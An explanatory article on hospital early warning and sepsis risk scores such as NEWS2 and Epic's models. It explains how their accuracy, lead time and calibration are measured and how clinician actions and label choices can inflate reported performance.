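# Acting early on clinical risk scores: calibration, over-treatment and the evidence needed first

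## What is a clinical risk score, and how does it lead to treatment?

A clinical risk score is a number computed from a patient's data that estimates the chance of a specific event within a set time. On hospital wards, the event is usually deterioration, which researchers measure as death, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer to intensive care. Breathing, pulse and blood pressure often become abnormal hours beforehand, and hospitals compute risk scores hoping that staff will notice the change and treat the patient sooner.

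A model uses patient data to produce a risk score, and a score at or above a set threshold triggers an alert. The alert prompts someone to go to the bedside and decide on a treatment, which may or may not change the patient's outcome. An early warning system consists of the score, its threshold, the alert and the response expected of staff. Patients care about the outcome, but most published accuracy figures describe only the early steps in this process.

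Many alerts target sepsis or acute kidney injury. Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Acute kidney injury is a loss of kidney function over hours or days, which doctors detect from rising creatinine in the blood or falling urine output. Other alerts call a rapid response team, a group with critical care skills that comes to the bedside of ward patients who are getting worse.

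### History and current use

British hospitals adopted early warning scores without a common design. They chose different vital signs, weighted them differently and altered each other's charts, so the same patient could score differently on different wards. Few of these local scores had been formally evaluated, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). In 2007, a College task force called for a single score across the National Health Service (NHS). The College launched NEWS in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017.

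Members of the group that designed NEWS compared it with 33 other scores on almost 200,000 sets of vital signs from one UK hospital. NEWS was the best at ranking patients by their risk of cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care admission or death within 24 hours. Independent teams later reported good results elsewhere.

By 2017 more than three-quarters of NHS hospitals had adopted the score. It is now the standard for adults across NHS England, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026). *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score is also used in many settings outside the UK. Children have a separate score, which English hospitals already use for inpatients and are bringing into emergency departments this winter, according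 to *EDs to get new warning system to identify deteriorating health in children* (Kirby, 2026).

Other hospitals rely on models built into the electronic health record. The US company Epic Systems holds 41.3% of the inpatient market for such records, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Epic released its Deterioration Index in 2017, and hundreds of hospitals have adopted it, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023).

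### NEWS2: a points score

A nurse can work out NEWS2 with a pen. Each of six routine measurements earns 0 to 3 points according to how far it lies from the normal range, and a patient on supplemental oxygen gets 2 more. Take an invented patient, two days after bowel surgery:

| Measurement | Reading | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respiration rate | 22 per minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
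| Supplemental oxygen | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 104 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 98 per minute | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

None of these readings is alarming alone. The sum is what matters, and a patient can reach 12 points without a single extreme value.

At a total of 5 or 6, a ward doctor or acute team nurse should review the patient urgently, and staff should take observations at least hourly. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills should make an emergency assessment, and staff should monitor the patient continuously.

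The designers set the points by reviewing the weightings in older scores and adjusting them on clinical opinion. A NEWS2 of 6 therefore gives a probability only once someone has counted what happened to earlier patients with the same total. The Royal College of Physicians cites such a count for 2,003 emergency department patients with sepsis, in which 5.5% of those who first scored 0–4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% at 5–6 and 27.6% at 9 or above. Another group of patients with the same totals could have quite different death rates.

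### The Epic Deterioration Index: a fitted model

The Deterioration Index takes its weights from data. It is an ordinal logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of machine learning. A model of this type multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of the event, the x's are the patient's measurements, and a computer chooses a and the b's to fit the records of past patients. "Ordinal" means that the outcomes are ranked by severity. Byrd and colleagues describe the outcomes in Epic's model as an escalation of care within 12 hours (intensive care transfer, or a call to the rapid response or resuscitation team) and death within 38 hours. The output runs from 0 to 100, and the software recalculates it every 15 minutes. Hospitals can set one threshold for medium risk and another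 for high.

The index uses 16 patient variables, according to *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021), a guide that the Texas hospital group Houston Methodist wrote for its staff. Anyone can look up the NEWS2 points and dispute them. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic, by contrast, has not published its model's parameters or the details of its training. A hospital that wants to know how well the index works therefore has to test it on its own patients.

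### From the score to the outcome

The patient with 6 points has a score only because somebody measured her vital signs, and that is the first step that can fail. Surveys cited by the Royal College of Physicians link about a third of potentially preventable UK deaths to poor clinical monitoring. A patient who scores 0 may wait 12 hours for the next set of observations.

Computer models have gaps of their own. When Joshi and colleagues built a model at a hospital in Wigan, one blood test, a marker of strain on the heart, was missing 92% of the time. They filled the gaps with a normal value, reasoning that doctors had seen no need for the test. That is sensible unless a doctor should have ordered it and didn't. (In this case it hardly mattered, because the model performed about as well without the test.)

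The model may not suit the patient. The College advises against using NEWS2 in pregnancy and in children under 16, whose bodies respond differently to acute illness, and warns that it can be misleading in patients with spinal cord injury. A patient with a long-standing abnormality, such as fast breathing, scores the same points for it at every round of observations and can trigger repeated alerts without getting worse. When a score is a probability, that probability may also be wrong.

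A score prompts action when it reaches a set threshold. The original National Early Warning Score (NEWS) treated one extreme reading as equal to a total score of 5. A later analysis of a large patient dataset found that escalating care on single extreme readings would increase workload by 40% compared with a trigger of 5 or more, but detect only 3% more adverse outcomes. The Royal College of Physicians downgraded the single-reading trigger in 2017.

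An alert can take many forms, even when the score behind it is the same:

- The pilot in *Enhancing in-Hospital Patient Safety With the Epic Deterioration Index* had no pop-up messages at all. Charge nurses on a 30-bed unit watched a patient list and acted on it.
- On the four medical units in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a high score sent an alert that started a joint review by nurses and physicians.
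- The system summarised by Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, called the rapid response team automatically.

These are three different early warning systems built on one risk score, so a result from one may not apply to the others. The designers of NEWS faced the same problem. If hospitals respond to a score in different ways, nobody can tell whether a poor result comes from the score or from a slow response.

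Even if the alert for the surgical patient reaches a nurse, that nurse may have already answered a dozen false alerts that shift. At the Wigan hospital, only 16% of NEWS2 alerts at scores of 7 or above were correct by the researchers' criteria, and Joshi and colleagues describe staff who discount alerts or respond late as a result. The person who responds may also be too junior. When the Royal College of Emergency Medicine reviewed a national database of clinical incidents, it found repeated failures to pass unstable patients to a sufficiently senior clinician.

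A risk score sometimes directly affects how soon a patient is treated. English guidance on suspected sepsis, as summarised by Primary Care Notebook, bases the timing of antibiotics on the patient's NEWS2 band. Doctors may defer antibiotics for up to 6 hours while they investigate a patient who scores 1–4, but for no more than 3 hours if the patient is in the next band up. One extra point for a fast pulse, taking the score from 4 to 5, can therefore halve the time doctors have to find out whether the patient has a bacterial infection.

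A score can also encourage the wrong treatment. Some patients, most of them with chronic lung disease, retain carbon dioxide when they receive too much oxygen, so their target saturation is 88–92%. The original NEWS could give such patients 3 points for low saturation and 2 for being on oxygen, even when their saturation was within that range. Giving more oxygen would lower the score but could seriously harm the patient. Clinicians raised the problem after NEWS was launched, and NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for this group.

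Even prompt and correct treatment may not change the outcome. Byrd and colleagues reviewed the records of 50 patients who deteriorated while the Epic index ran unseen in the background. Of the 43 events for which they reported preventability, they judged 23 clearly not preventable and another 16 unlikely to have been preventable. The review was small and exploratory, and it relied on hindsight. But if its judgements are roughly right, a perfect alert would have done little for most of those patients.

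### A ward of 1,000 patients

The standard measures of accuracy are easiest to follow with one example. Suppose 1,000 ward patients are each scored once, and the score sorts them into three groups. We assume for now that its predicted risks are exactly right.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deteriorate | Do not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 686 |
| 6% | 200 | 12 | 188 |
| 24% | 100 | 24 | 76 |
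| **All** | **1,000** | **50** | **950** |

The overall event rate of 5% is realistic. In one University of Michigan study reviewed by Patel and colleagues, the rate was 4.5% among 44,202 admissions.

If the threshold is set so that only the 24% group triggers an alert, staff receive 100 alerts. Of these, 24 are for patients who will deteriorate and 76 are false alarms.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event who are flagged, here 24 of 50, or 48%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event who are not flagged, here 874 of 950, or 92%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event, here 24 of 100, or 24%. The other 26 events happen to patients with no alert, and 14 of those are in the lowest-risk group because that group is so large.

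All three figures depend on the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the chance that a random patient with the event has a higher score than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The ward contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. Count a full point when the patient who deteriorates has the higher score and half a point for a tie:

- Each of the 24 events in the top group beats 874 patients and ties with 76, which gives 24 × (874 + 38) = 21,888.
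- Each of the 12 in the middle group beats 686 and ties with 188, which gives 12 × (686 + 94) = 9,360.
- Each of the 14 in the bottom group beats nobody and ties with 686, which gives 14 × 343 = 4,802.

The total is 36,050, and 36,050 / 47,500 is about 0.76. Real scores do about as well. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies of the Deterioration Index and got 0.79, with results at individual sites ranging from 0.63 to 0.85. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026) reviews 31 intensive care models, most of which fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

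An AUC of 0.76 gives no hint of how many alerts will be false, because that depends heavily on how common the event is. The link is clearest in odds, meaning patients with the event divided by patients without it:

odds after an alert = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

On this ward the multiplier is 0.48 / 0.08 = 6. The odds before are 50 to 950, and six times that is 24 to 76, the same 24% as before. Now keep the score's sensitivity and specificity fixed and change only the event rate:

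| Event rate | True alerts per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 48 | 72 | 40% |
| 5% | 24 | 76 | 24% |
| 1% | about 5 | about 79 | 6% |

The false alarms barely move. The true alerts dwindle, because there are fewer events to find.

An emergency department in Rome provides a real example of the bottom row. In *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026) studied 361,927 visits, of which 1.17% led to death or intensive care within 24 hours. A NEWS2 of 5 or more had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 91%, close to those in the invented ward, and a positive predictive value of 6.7%.

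The event rate also depends on what researchers count. In the hospitals that Byrd and colleagues studied, patients deteriorated in 10.3% of stays. But the index produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 0.7% of scores came within 12 hours before an event. At a threshold with 50% sensitivity, the positive predictive value per score was 2.1%, or about one true alert in 48. Many of those 48 would be repeat scores for the same patient, so the burden on staff is smaller than it sounds. Figures per score can't be compared with figures per patient.

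When events are rare, specificity matters most, and in Rome the nurses' triage was more specific than NEWS2. The top triage category, which nurses assigned on arrival from vital signs, symptoms and general appearance, had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96.5%. That makes the multiplier about 17, and the positive predictive value was 16.7% on the same patients. The comparison may slightly overstate the nurses' accuracy, because a high triage category could itself make admission to intensive care more likely. Even so, hospital staff already sort patients by risk, and a score has to improve on their judgement to justify its alerts.

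## Can a score look accurate and still warn too late?

A score can be right about a patient and still give staff no new information. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and an alert follows at one o'clock. If the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at two, many validation studies count that alert as a success that came an hour early.

How much of a score's accuracy comes from alerts like this depends on how researchers define the event, when they say it began and which of the model's many predictions they count. These choices matter even in external validation, where researchers test a finished model on patients from a hospital or period not used to build it. In several such tests, the results for Epic's sepsis model, a separate product from its Deterioration Index, have ranged from slightly worse than guessing to excellent.

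### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that researchers there tested the model on their own patients in 2021 and found an AUC of 0.63.

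The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 6 on its 100-point scale, the model generated alerts on 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The 843 cases it did flag made up 12% of the alerts. An alert therefore multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 1.9, compared with 6 on the invented ward.

The researchers also found that the model flagged 183 patients whom clinicians had not treated in time (before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards). These patients made up 7% of all sepsis cases, or one for every 38 alerts. Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine, reports that 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of the roughly 870 patients whom an early alert might have helped.

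Epic disputed the findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases and would not have changed the AUC. Michigan's own hospital committee had chosen the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

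The company also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. This is a fair point, and 183 is arguably the most useful number in the study, but it is a separate question whether finding those patients justifies nearly 7,000 alerts.

### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, attributed the gap to Epic's labels, the training records of which patients had sepsis and when. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

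Defining sepsis by billing codes and dating its onset from when a clinician acted can both make a model look better than it is. Billing practice varies between hospitals, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may never get the code. Staff may already have been worried in the hours before they acted, and the record will show signs of that worry. Singh said, in summary, that Epic had trained its model to find the sepsis that clinicians found, at the time they found it. The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

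Researchers still have no single definition to fall back on. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They scored it against three standard definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
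| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The model and the patients were the same in every row, so the difference between an AUC of 0.94 in one study and 0.85 in another may come only from the choice of definition.

Clinicians' behaviour also affects the newer labels. To apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, researchers usually look for a culture order and antibiotics together with worsening organ function, so a patient whom nobody tested or treated for infection can't count as a case.

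The formal onset can also come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Clinicians reading vignettes for a study may well think of sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. But if the estimate is roughly right, an alert three hours before the formal onset could come four hours after a doctor would have started treatment.

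### Clues that staff leave in the record

A model's inputs can contain the same information. A doctor's order for a blood culture is a clue that the patient may have an infection, whatever the result. The original Epic model even used antibiotics as an input.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which the models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. Even without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, they came close to the published results of models that used the full record.

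This differs from ordinary data leakage, in which a model uses information from the future, such as a discharge code. The culture order is already on file when the model makes its prediction, so checking the time stamps will not reveal a problem. But somebody ordered the culture only because they already suspected an infection, and by then an early warning is much less useful.

The invented ward shows how large the effect can be. Its score had an AUC of 0.76 and flagged 24 of the 50 patients who deteriorated. Suppose now that the hospital rescores everyone throughout the day and that those figures use each patient's highest score. Suppose also that 16 of the 24 reached the top group only after staff had begun to treat them, and that until then they were in the 2% group. If only scores from before treatment count, the 50 patients split into 8, 12 and 30 across the three groups:

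- The 8 in the top group earn 8 × 912 = 7,296 points.
- The 12 in the middle group earn 12 × 780 = 9,360.
- The 30 in the bottom group earn 30 × 343 = 10,290.

The total is 26,946 out of 47,500 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.57. Sensitivity falls from 48% to 16%, even though the model and the patients are the same.

### Counting only predictions made before treatment

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the original Epic model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) as a sign that staff had recognised the problem. In 85% of sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

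| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes predictions made after the patient already had sepsis, so it can't be used to measure early warning. The middle row is close to the 2021 result. In the bottom row, the model cannot rank patients.

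Using doctors' actions as clues may not explain all of the Epic model's 0.15 drop in AUC, because early prediction is also harder. The typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the formal criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 is more than half of the Epic model's, so perhaps more than half of Epic's loss came from the harder task and the rest from its reliance on what clinicians did.

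The dip below 0.5 may be partly an artefact. Kamran and colleagues scored each stay by its highest prediction before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, so they had little time to reach a high score. Patients without sepsis had longer, with a median stay of 86 hours.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the output of many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. These figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems.

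The new version was better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the new version's AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. Kamran and colleagues' main criticism of the old model therefore does not seem to apply to the new one, at least in hospitals that have retrained it.

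The evidence from Massachusetts is less tidy. Dutta and colleagues write that they found no significant loss of performance before clinical recognition. Yet when they kept only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. (A second measure, which tracks positive predictive value across thresholds, rose in the same analysis. The restriction may have changed the mix of patients as well as the timing.)

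Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour and had no blood count available, because the new model can't give a reliable score in that hour without one. These patients, who would have had no usable warning in practice, made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and between 10% and 20% at the other sites.

The model was also live during the study, which is a problem because an alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help to define sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant difference in sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely.

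Among patients the model flagged, the median warning ahead of clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four sites. But Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold to catch 60% of cases, so at least 40% of patients got no warning. If those patients are counted as having zero hours of warning, the median across all cases falls within the lowest quarter of the flagged group's warning times. Based on the published quartiles, that median is below 2.4 hours at Michigan and below 40 minutes at each of the other three sites.

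### One score per stay, or every score?

Those AUCs use a single score for each hospital stay, although the model produces a new one every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation per stay with evaluation per prediction, using 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area where the revised model ran with its output hidden from clinicians. The model's AUC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction.

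For a patient with sepsis, the per-stay method took the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else it took the highest score of the whole stay. A false alarm two days before a patient's sepsis therefore vanished from the count. The method also uses knowledge that no clinician has at the bedside, namely when the sepsis will begin. Finally, patients without sepsis had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alarms. (Models that predict low blood pressure have a selection flaw of their own, which a later section covers.)

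Tuttle and colleagues calculated the prediction-level result by going through each stay hour by hour, taking the highest score of the past two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. There were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 under the per-stay method. They then simulated a common remedy for alert fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. An early false alarm could then mute a later correct alert, and the AUC dropped to 0.53.

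The 0.62 is probably too low as a general figure. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 over 8 hours, both counting each prediction individually. Unlike Tuttle and colleagues, both teams had retrained the model locally. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results, so a model couldn't score well merely because it alerts most often in the first hours, when sepsis is most common.

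The better way to count depends on the purpose. The prediction-level figures roughly match what a nurse experiences when receiving alerts all day. The per-stay figures fit a decision that staff make once, such as adding a patient to a watch list.

Per-stay scoring can also understate a model's accuracy. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues applied a model trained on US intensive care patients to 40,132 stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis tended to have longer records than patients with it, so they had more chances to reach a high score by luck. Matching the length of observation in the two groups raised the per-stay AUC by 0.08.

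### New hospitals and easy patients

Moving the model to Berlin affected its results more than the method of counting did. With every prediction counted, its AUC was 0.84 on US patients held back from training and 0.67 in Berlin. At a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis, patients without sepsis set off 0.55 alarms per hour in Berlin, about twice the US rate. The labels may again explain some of the fall in AUC. The Berlin records had no culture data, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

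The mix of patients can change a score's AUC within one hospital group. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of encounters were emergency department visits that ended without admission. Most of those patients were at very low risk and easy to rank below someone with a serious infection. The AUC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, which is the more relevant figure for a ward.

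The original model showed a similar pattern in a study of nine hospitals. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. Validation in a mixed population can therefore hide weak performance in the patients staff worry about most.

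### Six scores at Yale

Hospitals can choose from several scores that predict general deterioration, but few studies test them on the same patients. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compares several across 362,926 encounters at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The outcome was death on the ward or transfer from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, and it occurred in 4.6% of encounters.

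| Score | Type | AUC | Median lead time at the high-risk threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eCART | Machine learning | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary model | 0.828 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Regression | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Points | 0.757 | 5 hours |

The scores' AUCs are a poor guide to their lead times. NEWS and the Rothman Index have almost the same AUC, yet one gave a median of 8 hours' warning and the other gave none. The Modified Early Warning Score had the lowest AUC but still gave more warning than Epic's index. Edelson and colleagues recorded a lead time of zero hours if the score never reached the threshold, so a median of zero means that at least half of the events had no advance warning.

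The threshold matters as much as the score. At a lower threshold, all six gave a median of at least 20 hours, but most alerts were false. Positive predictive value ranged from 6.3% for the Epic index to 17.3% for eCART. At that setting eCART would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations, which is a large saving in staff time. (Edelson and Churpek are among eCART's developers, so an independent replication would be valuable.)

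Edelson and colleagues studied a single health system, so the gain from machine learning may be smaller elsewhere.

The longer lead times are also hard to interpret. A quarter of eCART's lead times at the high-risk threshold were 69 hours or more, and an alert almost three days before a transfer may have had little to do with it. Lead time also depends on when clinicians decide to transfer a patient and when a bed is free. If a doctor asks for an intensive care bed at noon and the bed comes free at six, an alert at one o'clock is recorded as having five hours of lead time, even though it came after the doctor's request.

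### Testing whether a signal comes first

Yang and colleagues propose measuring lead time against the staff's own awareness. Nobody can observe when a clinician starts to worry, so researchers choose a recognition proxy in advance, a visible sign such as the first written note of suspicion or the first relevant test order.

Judging whether a score warns in time also requires knowing when the change in the patient became recognisable, which can't be determined from the model's output or the staff's reaction. Expert reviewers therefore read each patient's record as it stood at successive times and judge at each one whether the patient has departed from the expected course. They don't see later notes, the model's output or the outcome, and the files of patients who developed complications are mixed with those of patients who didn't.

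Take the invented patient recovering from bowel surgery. The reviewers say no to her 06:00 record and yes to her 10:00 record, so the change became recognisable somewhere in between. At 15:00 a doctor orders a blood culture, which is the proxy. The meaning of an alert now depends on when the score first reaches its threshold:

| Score reaches the threshold | Interpretation |
| --- | --- |
| By 06:00 | A forecast, since there was no recognisable change yet |
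| After 06:00 and up to 10:00 | Unclear whether the change was recognisable yet |
| After 10:00 and before 15:00 | Detection of the change before the proxy |
| At 15:00 or later | No lead over the staff |

The staff took 5 to 9 hours to respond to a recognisable change, so an alert that detected this change could have saved at most that much time.

The proposal involves three tests across many patients. First, researchers check that the reviewers' judgements are reproducible and clinically justified. Second, they measure how well the score separates patients with a recognisable change from those without one, and how many false alerts it produces. Third, they report how often the score reaches its threshold before the proxy, and by how long, and repeat the analysis with other proxies. The model has to run silently throughout, because a visible alert would change when staff react.

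Yang and colleagues present no data. Their method would take a lot of expert time, and reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. The proxies for recognition are also crude. A nurse may be uneasy for an hour before anyone orders a test, which makes the score look earlier than it was. A routine lactate test makes the score look later, because the test counts as recognition even though nobody had noticed anything.

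A hospital that can't afford expert reviewers can still choose a proxy, discard every prediction made after it and measure the remaining accuracy. Both Kamran and colleagues and Wong and colleagues have already shown that this is practical.

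## Do the predicted risks match what happens?

A score can rank patients well and identify them early enough to act, yet still overestimate or underestimate their risks. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the event. Calibration matters when staff treat patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold. If the predictions are too high, staff will treat some patients whose actual risk is below it.

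So far, the risks of 2%, 6% and 24% predicted by the invented ward's score have been exactly right. Suppose another model doubles them to 4%, 12% and 48%. Every patient keeps the same place in the ranking, so the AUC is still 0.76. But if the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, the correct model selects 100 patients and the doubling model selects 300. Of the extra 200 patients, 188 would have had no event.

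*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million UK patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and the NICE Framingham model 0.776. QRISK2 was well calibrated, and at a 20% risk threshold it selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The Framingham model overestimated risk and selected 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUC would therefore have meant treating almost twice as many men.

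### From the average to the whole curve

Statisticians describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. The least strict, mean calibration, compares the number of events with the number expected, which is the sum of the predicted risks. The doubling model's predicted risks add up to 28 + 24 + 48 = 100 events on the ward, but only 50 happen, so the ratio of observed to expected events is 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk.

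A model with a high AUC can still predict risks that are too low. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 among 894 women, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

The second level, weak calibration, also covers the spread of the predictions. Researchers take the model's predicted risk q for each new patient and fit a logistic recalibration formula to the outcomes:

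log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(q / (1 − q))

Here p is the actual chance of the event, a is the calibration intercept and b is the calibration slope. If a is 0 and b is 1, the formula returns the original prediction.

A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme: too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A slope above 1 means that they sit too close to the average. To report the intercept, researchers usually fix b at 1 and estimate a alone. A negative intercept then means that the model overestimates risk in general, and a positive one that it underestimates. (The sign is easy to get wrong. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, which compares calibration across racial groups, hospitals and insurers, describes a positive intercept as overestimation.)

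The ward shows why both numbers are necessary. The table adds a third, overconfident model, which ranks the patients in the same order as the other two:

| | Observed | Doubling model | Overconfident model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk, 700 patients | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Risk, 200 patients | 6% | 12% | 4% |
| Risk, 100 patients | 24% | 48% | 35% |
| Events | 50 | 100 expected | 50 expected |
| Intercept (ideal 0) | | −0.89 | 0 |
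| Slope (ideal 1) | | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The overconfident model predicts the right total number of events, so its mean calibration is perfect. Only the calibration slope shows that it is overconfident. A hospital that treated patients at a 30% threshold would treat all 100 in the top group, although their real risk is 24%.

Moderate calibration, the third level, requires predicted risks to match observed frequencies across the whole range. Researchers check this with a plot. Strong calibration requires a correct risk for every combination of patient characteristics. No real model achieves that, but researchers can get closer to it by checking important subgroups separately.

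### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfect predictions lie on the diagonal. The model overestimates risk where its points fall below the diagonal and underestimates it where they fall above. All three of the doubling model's points fall below the diagonal. The overconfident model's points are above the diagonal at low risks and below it at high risks, as is typical when the calibration slope is less than 1.

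Some researchers sort patients by predicted risk into five or ten equal groups and plot one point for each, while others draw a smooth curve. Grouping can hide errors because each point shows only the group's average. Where most patients are at low risk, the top tenth may include predictions of both 12% and 60%.

The part of the calibration curve near the treatment threshold matters most. If a hospital treats patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more, predicting 12% when the risk is really 6% changes who gets treated, but predicting 80% when it is really 60% does not. It also helps to check how many patients each part of the curve is based on, since there are often only a few at the far right.

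Van Calster and colleagues (2019) suggest at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. At the ward's event rate of 5%, that takes 4,000 patients. A sample of 1,000 would reveal the doubling model's error but not a subtler one, because 24 events among 100 patients are compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 17% to 33%.

### Why a single number can mislead

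Many studies report a single number instead of the plot, commonly the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The score combines calibration and ranking, so it can't measure either one separately. On the ward, a model that gives everybody a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on the plot and has a Brier score of 0.0475. The overconfident model is worse calibrated but scores better, at 0.0446, because telling patients apart lowers its score more than exaggerating their risks raises it.

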